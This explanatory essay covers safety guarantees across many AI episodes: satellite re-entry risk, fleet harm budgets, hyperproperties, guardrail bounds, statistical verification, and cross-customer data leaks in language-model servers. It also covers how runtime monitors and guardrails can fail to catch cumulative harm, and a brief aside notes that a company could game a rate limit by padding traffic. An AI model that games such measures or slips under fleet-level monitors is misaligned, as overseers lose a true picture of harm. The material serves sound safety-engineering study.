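# Safety guarantees across many AI episodes, users and deployments

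## Why a limit on each episode does not limit the total

Most safety requirements on a machine or computer program apply to one use at a time. For example, a flight must land safely, or an answer must contain no dangerous instructions. Safety guarantees across many episodes apply to all of a system's uses together. They need their own definitions and methods, because a widely used system can meet every requirement on single uses and still do an unacceptable amount of harm to the public in total. The problem is especially acute for AI systems, since one model may serve a very large number of people at once, but regulators in other fields met it earlier. The disposal of old satellites is a simple case.

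### One satellite, and ten thousand

When a satellite falls back through the atmosphere at the end of its life, some pieces may reach the ground. Under a 2001 US government guideline, the risk that one such re-entry injures or kills somebody must stay below 1 in 10,000. The guideline counts only fragments that land with more than 15 joules of energy, about enough to seriously hurt a person. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Report to Congress Reentry Disposal of Satellites* (2023) traces how the figure spread to other rules. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses commercial satellites, now applies it to each spacecraft separately.

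If 10,000 satellites are each exactly at the limit, the expected number of casualties, meaning the average over many imagined repetitions, is 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1. If the re-entries are independent, the chance that nobody is hurt is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that at least one person is hurt is therefore about 63%, although every satellite complied.

Congress had asked the FAA about this risk because companies were planning constellations, networks of thousands of satellites in low orbit. The FAA hired the Aerospace Corporation, a research organisation, to estimate it. Its engineers assumed that twelve constellations proposed by 2021 would be complete by 2035, with 54,902 satellites in orbit and 9,818 of them re-entering each year. They scaled their estimate of surviving debris from a single NASA prediction, that a 560-kilogram Iridium communications satellite would leave about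 6 square metres of "casualty area", the area within which a person would be struck. At that rate, a 286-kilogram Starlink, SpaceX's internet satellite, leaves about 3 square metres. They multiplied this area by the expected casualties per square metre, which depend on how many people live under the orbit. For a Starlink on a common orbit, the result is roughly 0.6 expected casualties per 10,000 re-entries, which is within the limit.

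Added over all 9,818 re-entries, the estimate for 2035 came to 0.61 expected casualties a year. The figure for everything that re-entered in 2021 was 0.072. Starlink satellites contribute about 0.53 of the 0.61, and on the Aerospace Corporation's own assumptions every one of them passes the test. (The FAA's report at one point reads 0.61 as a 61% chance of a death. That confuses an average with a probability: if casualties arrive independently, an average of 0.61 a year means a chance of about 46% of at least one.)

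SpaceX rejected the estimate in a letter of 9 October 2023. According to Space.com's *SpaceX counters FAA claims that its reentering Starlink satellites could hurt or kill people*, SpaceX called the analysis "deeply flawed" and said it does not apply to Starlinks, which burn up completely, unlike the older Iridium design. SpaceX had told the FCC the same in 2021, and the FCC had accepted it. In a statement carried by the television station KTVZ, the Aerospace Corporation replied that it was in touch with SpaceX and others "to review and update the data."

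The dispute is over the risk from each satellite, not over multiplying it by the number of satellites. If SpaceX is right, Starlink's share of the risk disappears and the estimate for 2035 falls to about 0.08, close to the risk in 2021, as the FAA concedes. The lack of injuries so far can't settle the dispute. SpaceNews reported the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell's count of 358 Starlinks already de-orbited. At the Aerospace Corporation's rate, those would have caused about 0.02 casualties on average, so both sides would expect none. At the same rate, they would also have dropped about a thousand hazardous fragments. Looking for those is a better test, but a hard one, since most would have fallen in the sea.

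A limit per satellite limits neither the collective risk nor the risk to any one person, because both grow with the number of satellites. The individual risk rises about eightfold between 2021 and 2035, when the Aerospace Corporation puts it at about 1 in 13 billion a year. Across 8 billion people, that gives the same collective risk of 0.6. According to the FAA's report, individual risk is the better measure for events this rare, which is a reasonable argument for not worrying about the total. Whether a rule ought to limit individual or collective risk is a judgement about values.

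As of the 2023 report, regulators had recognised the gap but not closed it. A 2019 revision of the guideline says that programmes with 100 or more spacecraft should limit their cumulative risk, but it doesn't set a limit or explain how to measure the risk. When the FCC asked for comments, companies with large constellations preferred to keep assessing each spacecraft separately, while commenters without them preferred a cumulative assessment. The FAA also licenses launches individually, and its report states that "the number of launches does not matter." An annual cap would need rules on whether applicants share the allowance equally or the first to apply takes what it needs, and on whether a satellite counts in the year it goes up or the year it comes down, which nobody knows precisely in advance.

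### Episodes, traces and fleets

An *episode* is one bounded use of a system, such as a conversation with a chatbot, an AI agent's task, a flight, or the re-entry of one satellite. A *trace* is the full record of what happened in one episode. A *fleet* is all the episodes of a system over a stated period, across every user, copy and deployment, so the 9,818 re-entries forecast for 2035 form a fleet.

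A *trace property* is a requirement that can be checked from one trace, such as "no fragment hit anyone". A *per-episode guarantee* is a proved or tested claim about each episode taken alone, often with a probability, such as at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that an episode violates the trace property. A cap on the year's casualties is a requirement on a set of traces, which computer scientists call a *hyperproperty*, because no single trace can show whether the fleet stayed under the cap.

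Guaranteed safe AI is an ambitious programme for obtaining safety guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines it by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it fails to, assuming the world model is right. One of the paper's nearer-term examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A general chatbot would be much harder, because someone would have to define harmful advice formally and model what users do with it. The paper is a position paper that sets out an agenda more than a finished method. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes the approach among its research areas.

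The specification in this framework can cover more than one episode. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to encode criteria for the risk that society will bear, and they say it may contain hyperproperties. They also describe the "societal risk curve", which limits how many adverse events of each size may happen per year and so applies to the fleet as a whole. Still, a guarantee covers only what the specification includes, and most of their worked examples concern a single task, such as translating a program so that it behaves like the original or making a medical diagnosis that fits the symptoms.

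They also note that a guarantee weakens over more steps. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system proved safe relative to that model over n steps is then safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound is 99.9% over a thousand steps and 37% over a million.

### A bound on one action

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, work out one part of the programme in detail. They want a guardrail that computes an upper bound on the probability that an AI agent's next action will cause harm in that context, and blocks the action if the bound exceeds a threshold C. This is difficult because nobody knows the true probability, and there is only a range of theories about the world that fit the data more or less well.

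Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of harm by the highest value that any sufficiently plausible theory predicts. Their method gives each theory a weight, updates the weights by Bayes' rule as data arrive, and ranks the theories by weight. A theory counts as plausible if it holds at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this bound never falls below the true probability of harm at any time or in any context. The proof requires the true theory to be on the list from the start, and α to be smaller than δ times the true theory's initial weight. The paper acknowledges open problems, including how to compute the weights for any realistic set of theories and how to avoid blocking nearly everything.

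Even if all of that worked, some risk would remain, as their own experiment shows. An agent plays a game with ten options, and a reward above a certain level counts as an explosion and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts at most 25 moves. One of the guardrails they tested "cheats" by using the exact probability of harm for each move. With a strict threshold, it prevented nearly all explosions, but with the threshold C set at 0.1, explosions were common. A footnote gives the extreme case, in which every move has a 0.1 chance of harm and the chance of an explosion within 25 moves is 1 − 0.9<sup>25</sup>, or about 93%.

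That guardrail worked as its designers specified. A ten per cent threshold is a poor choice for a game of 25 moves, though it might be tolerable for a single move.

### From one episode to the fleet

Two facts of probability turn a bound on one episode into a bound on many. The first is the *additivity of expectation*. If X<sub>i</sub> is the harm done in episode i, then

E[X<sub>1</sub> + … + X<sub>N</sub>] = E[X<sub>1</sub>] + … + E[X<sub>N</sub>],

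so N episodes with an expected harm of at most h each have an expected total of at most N × h. The other is the *union bound*: the chance that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their separate chances,

P(A<sub>1</sub> or … or A<sub>N</sub>) ≤ P(A<sub>1</sub>) + … + P(A<sub>N</sub>).

The union bound holds because averages add. Whenever at least one event happens, the number of events that happen is one or more, so the probability of at least one event cannot exceed the average number of events. That average is the sum of the events' individual probabilities.

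The union bound and the sum of expected casualties both hold even if episodes depend on each other, which makes them more useful than the calculation with 0.9999 above. Suppose the 10,000 satellites might share a flaw. With probability 1 in 10,000 they do, and every satellite injures someone; otherwise none does. Each satellite is still exactly at the limit and the expected number of casualties is still 1, but the chance of any casualty falls from 63% to 0.01%, and a bad year now has 10,000 casualties. The union bound allows any chance up to 100%, which is correct in both cases but not very informative. Adding expected casualties therefore gives a reliable average but doesn't show how bad a bad year could be. Starlink satellites do share a design, and if SpaceX is wrong about how they burn up, it is probably wrong about thousands of them together.

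By the union bound, the chance of any harm over N actions approved by the guardrail is at most δ + N × C. The δ is counted once because the proof covers all times together, while C is added for every action. For a game of 25 moves, with δ at 0.01 and C at 0.002, the bound is 0.06. For a million such games played by a system that learns from one shared stream of data, N is 25 million, and C would have to be 4 in 10 billion to keep N × C at 0.01.

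The expected total therefore depends on N, which a per-episode guarantee does not specify. Suppose a developer shows that a conversation with its chatbot leads to serious harm with a probability of at most 1 in 10 million. That is very safe for a system with a few thousand users, but at a billion conversations a day it allows an expected 100 serious harms a day, or 36,500 a year. To bring the expected number down to one a year at that volume, the developer would need a bound of about 1 in 365 billion. N can also grow long after the limit is set. The Space Safety Coalition, an industry group quoted in the FAA's report, observes that the international debris guidelines were written for the traffic foreseen at the time, before constellations of thousands of satellites.

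Knowing N is not enough if the specification ignores small harms. Many specifications are yes-or-no. In the guardrail paper, for example, harm is a variable that equals 1 or 0, so whoever defines it must decide how much harm counts as 1. Suppose a verifier correctly proves that a shopping assistant never breaks a rule that no customer may lose more than a dollar through its errors. If the assistant still costs each customer five cents an episode, a billion episodes a day cost customers $50 million a day, or about $18 billion a year. Adding up the per-episode bounds would have revealed this loss only if they limited the expected loss rather than the probability of losing more than a dollar.

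The re-entry rule has such a line at 15 joules, so it does not count fragments too light to hurt a person on the ground. But small fragments can still endanger aircraft. The Aerospace Corporation estimated that in 2035 the chance of an airliner hitting a small piece that forces the crew to take emergency action would be 0.03 a year, compared with 0.0007 for a collision that brings an aircraft down. It adds that designing satellites to break up more thoroughly could reduce the number of large fragments and increase the number of small ones. An operator that optimises for the official measure could therefore shift some of the harm to fragments that the measure leaves out.

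Some harms arise only from many episodes together. Suppose a financial assistant advises 50,000 customers of the same bank, on the same morning, to move their savings elsewhere. The advice may be prudent for each customer, and a reviewer with the full trace of any one conversation would find nothing to object to, but together the withdrawals could make the bank fail. Additivity does not help, because it sums the harms of separate episodes, and here each of those is zero. Tightening the per-episode bound does not help either, even with a proof that no conversation ever contains bad advice. A requirement that ruled out the bank run would have to cover more than one conversation at a time.

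## Average response time: a requirement on all episodes together

Computer scientists already have a theory of requirements that cover many episodes at a time. Its standard example is a limit on a server's mean response time, the average delay between a request and its answer. Contracts for online services often set such a limit. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) compares two versions of it. One requires the mean to be below one second in each execution (episode), and the other requires the mean over all executions to be below one second.

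Suppose ten customers use a booking site and each makes the same number of requests. Nine of them wait half a second on average and the tenth waits four seconds. The overall mean is 0.85 seconds, so the site meets the limit over all executions, even though the tenth customer's execution is far too slow.

### Sets of traces, and sets of those sets

Clarkson and Schneider model a trace as an infinite sequence of states, and if a run stops they repeat its last state forever. A system is a set of traces, containing everything the system might do. A trace property P is also a set of traces, namely the acceptable ones. A system T satisfies P if all its traces are acceptable:

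T ⊆ P.

A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of traces. It lists the acceptable systems, and T satisfies H if T is on the list:

T ∈ H.

Suppose there are only three possible traces, a, b and c, and the trace property P is {a, b}. The systems that satisfy P are {a}, {b} and {a, b}. Together with the empty set, which doesn't count as a system, these are all the subsets of P. Clarkson and Schneider call this collection the *lift* of P. It is a hyperproperty that expresses the same policy as P. Every trace property can be expressed as a hyperproperty in this way.

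Some requirements on a whole system cannot be expressed as a trace property, and a limit on mean response time is one of them. Suppose the limit is one second. Let a be a trace with one response that takes 0.4 seconds, and b a trace with one response that takes 1.4 seconds. The system {a, b} has a mean of 0.9 seconds and meets the limit. If some trace property P expressed the limit, both a and b would have to belong to P. But then the system {b} would also satisfy P, even though its mean is 1.4 seconds. So no such P exists, because whether b is acceptable depends on the system's other traces.

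Wayne makes the same point in *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties*, a guide for programmers, with an argument between two people. If you claim that your server always responds within 10 milliseconds, I can refute you with one slow trace. If you claim that it does so on average, you can dismiss my slow trace as an outlier, and I have to show that the average over all traces is more than 10 milliseconds.

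### What a finite amount of evidence can settle

Computer scientists have long distinguished between safety and liveness properties of single traces. A safety property rules out some "bad thing", such as writing to the network after reading a private file. The bad thing must occur within a finite stretch of the trace, and nothing later can undo it. A liveness property requires some "good thing", such as an eventual answer to every request. No finite stretch of a trace can prove a violation, because the answer might still come.

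Clarkson and Schneider extend both ideas to sets of traces. They imagine an observer who watches a system run and can restart it at any time. After a while the observer has a finite set of finite pieces of traces, which they call an observation. A system *extends* an observation if every piece in it is the beginning of one of the system's traces. With these terms the definitions are short:

- H is *hypersafety* if every system that violates H extends some observation M such that no system extending M satisfies H.
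- H is *hyperliveness* if every observation can be extended to a system that satisfies H.

Finite evidence is therefore enough to prove any violation of a hypersafety requirement permanently, though it can never rule out that a system meets a hyperliveness requirement. Many requirements are neither, but Clarkson and Schneider prove that each of these is the intersection of a hypersafety requirement and a hyperliveness requirement.

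"Hyperproperties" (Clarkson and Schneider) classifies a limit on mean response time as hyperliveness. Whatever delays an observer has recorded, the system may also have a trace with enough quick responses to bring the overall mean within the limit. For example, if the limit is one second and the observer has recorded 1,000 responses of 5 seconds each, another 4,445 responses of 0.1 seconds bring the mean below it. A limit on the maximum response time is instead the lift of an ordinary safety property, since one slow response violates it permanently.

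### A total stays over its cap

A cap on total harm, instead of delay, is hypersafety if each episode's harm is never negative and can only grow as the episode goes on. If a fleet's total exceeds the cap B, then a finite number of episodes, each cut off at some finite point, already add up to more than B. The pieces have to be long enough to differ from each other, so that no two can be the beginning of the same trace. Later episodes can add to this sum but can't reduce it.

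A cap on total harm is not a trace property. With a cap of $100, two different episodes that each cause $60 of harm are acceptable separately but not together. If every harm is at least one cent, 10,001 traces are always enough to show that a fleet has broken this cap. A requirement with such a fixed number k is called *k-safety*. If harms can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number is enough.

The difference between a total and a mean matters a lot for a growing product. Suppose a regulator allows at most ten serious harms a year, and also at most one per million conversations. By the end of January, a chatbot has had 12 serious harms in 3 million conversations, so it has broken both limits. Over the rest of the year it has 20 million more conversations, all harmless. Its rate falls to about 0.5 per million, which is within the limit, but its total is still 12. A company could even lower the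 rate on purpose by sending its own chatbot harmless questions.

Clarkson and Schneider find the same split in the leakage of secrets. A cap on the total information a program leaks over any series of experiments is hypersafety, but a requirement on the channel capacity, the maximum rate at which information can leak, is hyperliveness because later behaviour can always change the rate.

A cap on a total is no longer hypersafety if an operator may subtract compensation payments or the benefits of good episodes, because the total can then come back under the cap. A limit on a mean can be violated permanently if the period has a closing date. The systems in this theory can always have one more trace, but a mean over one calendar year becomes final on 31 December. The proof of a violation may therefore arrive only when the year is over.

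A more serious complication is that many risk budgets cap *expected* harm rather than actual harm. Suppose a fleet of satellites has a budget of one expected casualty and exactly meets it. If casualties occur independently, there is still about a 26% chance of two or more. Observed casualties therefore give only statistical evidence about whether an operator exceeded its budget, and two casualties would not prove that it had.

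### Identical episodes count once

Clarkson and Schneider write their limit as the mean of the union of the sets of response times in all traces. A set contains each of its members only once, so repeated response times are counted once. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, 999 take 1.8 seconds and one takes 0.1 seconds. The set of response times is {0.1, 1.8}, and its mean is 0.95 seconds, so the system passes even though the average wait was about 1.8 seconds. They offer the formula as an illustration, and this flaw doesn't affect their classification, but a contract that copied the formula could accept a system that is too slow.

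Totals have the same problem. If two customers have exactly the same conversation with a chatbot and each loses $40, their traces may be identical. A set counts identical traces only once, so the total would be $40 instead of $80. The simplest fix is to put a unique identifier, such as a serial number, in every trace. The theory allows this, since Clarkson and Schneider leave open what a state records. Another fix is to weight each distinct trace by how often it occurs.

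A repair of this kind is also needed because, in this theory, a system contains every trace it *could* produce, so a one-in-a-billion failure and an everyday success each appear once. To describe a fleet, which consists of the episodes that did happen, the model needs either a log with identifiers or a probability for each trace. The theory can accommodate probabilities by recording the chance of each step in the states.

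### Removing permitted behaviour

Engineers often begin with a loose specification and narrow it until only one program is left, a practice called *refinement*. Each step may remove permitted behaviour but not add any. This is safe for trace properties, because if every trace in a set is acceptable, so is every trace in any subset.

Refinement doesn't always preserve hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Someone who sees a 1 can't be certain of the secret bit, since the program might output a 1 whatever the bit is. But one refinement always outputs the secret bit. They show that refinement always preserves exactly those hyperproperties that are *subset-closed*, which means that every subset of an acceptable system is also acceptable. All hypersafety requirements are subset-closed.

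Removing some of a system's permitted behaviours can break a limit on its mean response time. Suppose a help-desk assistant can either answer from a store of old answers, which takes 0.2 seconds, or run a new search, which takes 1.6 seconds. If it does each half the time, the mean is 0.9 seconds. Then somebody switches off the store because a few of its answers are out of date, and the mean rises to 1.6 seconds. This happens even though every remaining behaviour was permitted before and the assistant still meets a rule that no response may take more than two seconds.

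The mean can also rise when nobody is worse off. Suppose 900 of an assistant's 1,000 episodes are harmless and the other 100 cost customers five cents each. The total is $5 and the mean is half a cent, which is below the cap of one cent. The company then moves 600 of the harmless episodes to a cheaper model. The assistant's total is still $5, but its mean over the remaining 400 episodes is 1.25 cents, which is above the cap.

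A cap on the total still holds after this kind of narrowing, which removes episodes. It may no longer hold if the number of episodes stays the same but the behaviour within them changes. Suppose an assistant will answer a million questions, each time choosing with equal probability between a method that does no harm and one that costs the customer two cents. The expected total is $10,000. If an update makes it always use the harmful method, every answer is still one that the old version might have given, but the total doubles to $20,000. A developer who wants a cap that holds through any later narrowing has to show that the worst combination of permitted behaviours stays below it, which is a much stronger claim than showing that the usual mixture does.

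### The fleet as one long trace

We can avoid hyperproperties by treating all the episodes as one trace. Clarkson and Schneider point out that a policy on several systems becomes a policy on one system if you combine them into a product, whose states are tuples of the separate states. We can do the same with episodes by writing everything that happens in a fleet into a single log, in order of time, and keeping a running total c of the harm so far. The budget then requires that c never exceed B, which is an ordinary safety property of one trace.

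It also comes with a standard method of proof, the invariance argument. You show that c is below B at the start and that no permitted step takes it above B. The system can guarantee the second condition by checking before each step that c + w ≤ B, where w is the most harm the step could do. For example, suppose a refund agent has a $10,000 budget for mistaken losses and has used $9,970. It may take a step that could lose $20, but if a step could lose $50, it must pass the decision to a human.

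The method works for probabilities too. The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues holds each action to the same fixed threshold. Suppose it instead kept a running total of its bounds for each action and blocked any action that would take the total above B. By the union bound, the chance of any harm would be at most δ + B, where δ is the chance that any of the bounds is wrong. This limit doesn't depend on the number of actions, so nobody has to predict that number. But the total can reach B quickly. If B is 0.01 and the bound for each action is one in a billion, the guardrail can allow only 10 million actions, which a fleet taking a billion actions a day would reach in about 15 minutes.

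Even the bank run is an ordinary safety violation in this picture. The log records how many customers of one bank the assistant has advised to move their savings that morning, and a rule can stop the assistant when that number reaches 2,000.

This moves the difficulty from the logic to the world model and the monitor. The world model has to predict what one customer will do with the advice to verify a single conversation, but verifying the long trace requires it to predict how many people will use the system, how their actions affect each other and which faults the copies share. In the bank example, it would need to include the bank's reserves. Small errors also matter more over a long trace. If the world model may be wrong once in a million steps, the lower bound of Dalrymple and colleagues is 99.9% for an episode of a thousand steps. For the long trace of a fleet, which might have a billion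 steps, the bound falls to about e<sup>−1000</sup>, which is useless as a guarantee.

The monitor must cover every episode, including those of copies that customers run on their own servers. It must also estimate each harm at the time, but bad tax advice might be discovered only a year later, so the logged total can be below the cap when the true total is above it. The copies must also share one running total. If two data centres both read a total of $9,970 and each approves a step that then loses $20, the total reaches $10,010, which exceeds a $10,000 cap. Dividing the budget in advance solves this, because two data centres with $5,000 each can't exceed $10,000 together. But one may then run out while the other still has money left.

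According to Wayne, researchers usually study service levels, such as response time, as probabilistic properties of single traces. He adds that many papers mention service levels as examples of hyperproperties, but nobody tries to specify them that way.

### Logics that count, average and find the worst case

Anyone who wants to write the requirement directly on the set of traces can now use one of several formal languages that handle quantities. These languages differ in what they can express.

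Finkbeiner, Hahn and Torfah (2019), in *Model Checking Quantitative Hyperproperties*, added counting to HyperLTL, a language for requirements that compare several traces. Their operator # counts the traces that satisfy some condition. A cap of 100 harmful episodes would look like this:

#σ : ID. ◇harm<sub>σ</sub> ≤ 100

It requires that harm occur at some point in at most 100 traces σ, distinguished by their identifiers. The operator counts two traces separately only if they differ in the features named before the full stop in the formula. If the formula named the type of harm there instead of the identifier, a thousand frauds of the same type, recorded in the same way, would count as one.

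Plain HyperLTL can express the same limit, but only by naming 101 traces and requiring that at least two are identical or at least one is not harmful. A checking program then has to follow 101 copies of the system at once. Finkbeiner and colleagues replace the copies with a counter, and a counter that goes up to a million needs only 20 bits. Their prototype ran out of time on an 8-bit password, according to Sahai, Subramanyan and Sinha (2020) in *Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties Using Trace Enumeration Relations*. Sahai and colleagues let the limit be a formula instead of a fixed number, so that it can grow with the size of the system.

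One of their examples shows when a count of traces gives a probability. Peggy claims that her two hats have different colours, and Victor is colour-blind. He goes behind a curtain, either swaps the hats or doesn't, and asks her which he did. If the hats are the same colour, she has to guess. After R rounds there are 2<sup>R</sup> equally likely series of answers, and 2<sup>R</sup> − 1 of them contain a mistake that exposes her. Her chance of not being caught is therefore 1 in 2<sup>R</sup>, or 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds. Conversations with a chatbot are not equally likely, so counting the possible harmful ones tells you almost nothing about how often they happen.

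*Quantitative Language Automata* (Henzinger, Kebis and colleagues, 2025) shows how to specify averages over a whole system. An automaton reads a trace and attaches a number to each step, such as 1 when a server is on and 0 when it is off. One rule turns these numbers into a value for the trace, such as their long-run average, which here is the server's uptime. A second rule handles automata that can read the same trace in more than one way. A third combines the values of all the traces by taking the worst or the expected value. Henzinger and colleagues say that their automata can't express limits on counts, and that the counting languages can't express averages over a whole system.

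Averaging each session's average response time can give a different result from averaging over all responses. Suppose two kinds of session are equally common, one with a single request that takes 5 seconds and the other with 99 requests that take 0.1 seconds each. The expected session average is 2.55 seconds, but the average over all responses, which Clarkson and Schneider limit, is about 0.15 seconds. A regulator who caps average harm should therefore specify whether the average is per conversation, per message or per user.

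These automata can total values over an endless trace only with discounting, which makes later steps count for less. To cap a total in whole dollars, the automaton can keep the running total in its states and take the maximum. Henzinger and colleagues also work out which values a computer can calculate. The calculation is fast when both of the upper layers use expected values. For most of the rules they study, no general algorithm can find the value of the worst trace when the automaton takes expected values over its own readings. The fast cases still assume that the system is a Markov chain with finitely many states and known probabilities, and nobody has a usable description of that kind for a large language model with its users.

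### A harm budget in Quantitative Hyper-Logic

The newest of these languages doesn't need a description of the system's insides. Ahmadian and Torfah (2026), in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties*, treat the system as a black box that produces traces at random. Their Quantitative Hyper-Logic has three main operators: 𝔼 takes the expected value over traces, and MAX and MIN take the largest and smallest. A formula produces a number, and the comparison with a limit happens outside it. For a fleet of N episodes with a total budget of B, the requirement is

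N × 𝔼π. harm(π) ≤ B.

The logic supplies the expected harm of one episode, and N has to come from somewhere else.

The operators can also be combined, and it's possible to restrict one of them to traces that stand in some relation to another trace. This allows a budget for the worst-off user:

MAX π₁ 𝔼π₂∼sameUser(π₁, π₂). harm(π₂) ≤ b.

Here π₁ does nothing except pick out a user. The expected value covers only that user's episodes, and MAX finds the user for whom it is highest. Without such a clause, a company could meet its overall budget while a small group of vulnerable people bore nearly all the harm. The bank run has the same form:

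MAX π₁ 𝔼π₂∼sameBankAndDay(π₁, π₂). withdraw(π₂) ≤ 0.01,

where withdraw(π) is 1 if the assistant advises the customer to move their savings and 0 if not. On the worst day for any bank, at most 1% of the conversations with its customers may contain that advice.

Ahmadian and Torfah check such formulas by sampling. One of their tests estimates an attacker's chance of guessing a password in one try when some passwords are more popular than others. MAX selects the best guess and 𝔼 gives its chance of success. With a trillion possible passwords, their program drew about 37 million samples in a little over five minutes and estimated 0.052, where the true value was 0.050. That's a good result, but they allowed an error of 0.02, and most harms that matter in AI are far rarer than that.

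### How many episodes a sample needs

To estimate expected values, Ahmadian and Torfah use Hoeffding's inequality, a classic result about averages. Suppose the harm in every episode lies between a and b, and you average N independent episodes. The chance that your average is off by ε or more is at most

2 exp(−2Nε² / (b − a)²).

If you want this chance to be no more than δ, you can solve for N:

N ≥ (b − a)² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

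Suppose harm is either 0 or 1 and you want 95% confidence, so δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. To estimate the mean to within 0.01, you need a random sample of 3.69 / 0.0002, or about 18,400 episodes, regardless of the size of the fleet. For the shopping assistant that costs customers five cents an episode on average and never more than a dollar, a sample of that size would give the average loss to within a cent.

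Rare harms take far more episodes to measure, because N grows with the inverse square of the margin of error. Estimating the mean to within one in a million takes about 1.8 trillion episodes, or five years of traffic at a billion conversations a day. Allowing one serious harm a year at that volume means a limit of 1 in 365 billion, and estimating a rate to within that margin takes about 2 × 10²³ episodes. A wide range of possible harms also increases N. If an episode can cause a loss of anything up to $1,000, estimating the average loss to within one cent takes 18 billion episodes.

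Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic here because it uses no information about the harms except their range. If you check 3 million independent episodes and find no harm, you can say with 95% confidence that the rate of harm is below one in a million, because at a higher rate the chance of finding none would be less than 5%. This test needs far fewer episodes than one based on Hoeffding's inequality. But it works only if none of the episodes contain harm, and it puts an upper limit on the rate without estimating it.

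More complicated formulas take more work to check. Ahmadian and Torfah divide the permitted error equally among the operators, so each operator in a formula with two gets half, and estimating an expected value then takes four times as many samples. MAX also needs a separate statistical method, extreme value theory, because knowing the average helps little in estimating the worst case. To sample from one user's episodes, their program draws episodes at random and throws away those that don't match. With a million equally active users, it would have to draw about 18 billion episodes to get 18,400 for one person. A company that sorts its logs by user would avoid this.

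All of these figures assume independent draws from one unchanging distribution. A developer who tests a model before release samples only questions its testers thought of, and users may ask different ones. After release, episodes from the same week may be affected by the same news event or faulty update, in which case a million of them can provide much less information than a million independent ones.

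The figures also hold only if someone can tell a harmful episode from a harmless one. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless episode in 10,000, the estimated rate will be too high by about 0.0001, however many episodes it checks. That is a hundred times the margin of error that 1.8 trillion samples would give.

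## One customer's data in another customer's answer: a requirement on pairs of episodes

Some harmful episodes have exactly the same transcript as harmless ones. Suppose Alice asks a shop's assistant which delivery address it has for her, and it answers "14 Mill Lane". The answer is fine if she lives there, but if it is Bob's address instead, the assistant has leaked another customer's data. Nobody can tell which happened from the transcript alone. Alice could recognize a wrong address, but she might not notice if the assistant gave her another customer's loyalty balance.

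Leaks like this are possible because companies serve many customers from shared systems. ChatGPT had one in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, the servers kept user information in a cache, a fast temporary store, and reached it through a shared pool of connections. If a user's request ended at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection, and somebody else's request could then receive it. Usually this caused an error, but if the leftover data matched the type requested next, it looked valid. Some users saw the titles of a stranger's chats. The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during one nine-hour window, though OpenAI believes that very few people's data actually reached somebody else.

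Servers for language models have more shared parts that can fail. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) lists routing errors, poorly separated sessions and caches that don't label their entries by customer, and warns that an AI agent may pass on another customer's data in its later steps. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) describes a test of a server that can save and restore the state of a conversation. One client restored another client's conversation in all 200 trials, although each client had its own valid key. The model then repeated the other client's secret in 126 trials. The other 74 are not evidence of partial protection, because the server had already handed over the conversation in those trials too.

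A company can turn part of this problem into an ordinary check on one trace. If the log records whose data each answer used, then "Alice's answers use only Alice's records" is a form of access control, which Clarkson and Schneider classify as a trace property. OpenAI added similar checks after the outage, to confirm that data from the cache belong to the user who asked for them. Such checks are easy to run, but they cover only the routes that somebody thought to label. For example, a server may save time by reusing its work on text it has already processed, so an unusually fast reply can reveal that another customer recently sent the same text. Fixing access to saved conversations wouldn't stop this leak.

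### Noninterference

A stronger requirement, *noninterference*, doesn't depend on knowing the routes. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined it in 1982 for computers that hold classified information. It requires that the actions of users with high clearances have no effect on what users with low clearances see. For an assistant, each customer in turn is treated as the low user and all the others as high users, so nothing that Bob does or stores may change what Alice sees.

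We can test this by running Alice's session twice and changing Bob's stored address from 14 Mill Lane to 3 Oak Street between the runs. If Alice's answer changes, it depends on Bob's record. Neither run shows this dependence on its own, which is why noninterference is a hyperproperty, a requirement on a set of traces.

For a deterministic system, two traces like these are always enough to prove a violation, so noninterference is *k-safety* with k = 2. An ordinary safety property is 1-safety. In Clarkson and Schneider's example for larger k, a system splits a secret into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it, and must never output all k across its executions. Proving a violation takes up to k traces, one for each share. If the requirement covers secrets with any number of shares, it is still hypersafety, but no fixed k is enough. Violations spread over an unknown number of episodes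 need other methods.

*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) introduced HyperLTL, which the previous section mentioned as the basis for a counting language. It extends LTL (linear temporal logic), a standard language for requirements on one trace over time, by giving names to several traces at once. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties*, use a formula that fits the assistant well:

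∀π. ∀π′. (O<sub>π</sub> = O<sub>π′</sub>) W (I<sub>π</sub> ≠ I<sub>π′</sub>)

For Alice's sessions, the symbols have these meanings:

- ∀π. ∀π′. means "for every pair of traces π and π′".
- I<sub>π</sub> is the input at the current step of trace π, meaning everything that may legitimately affect Alice's answer.
- O<sub>π</sub> is everything Alice receives at that step.
- W means "weak until". The condition on its left must hold at every step until the one on its right becomes true, or forever if that never happens.

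So in any two possible sessions, Alice must receive the same outputs for as long as her inputs are the same. Bob doesn't appear in the formula because it covers every pair of sessions, including pairs that differ only in his data.

The hard part is choosing what belongs in I. It has to include Alice's messages, her own records, the date, the product catalogue and the model version. If I omits the catalogue, any price change that alters her answer looks like a leak. If I includes the contents of a shared cache, a leak through that cache counts as a legitimate difference.

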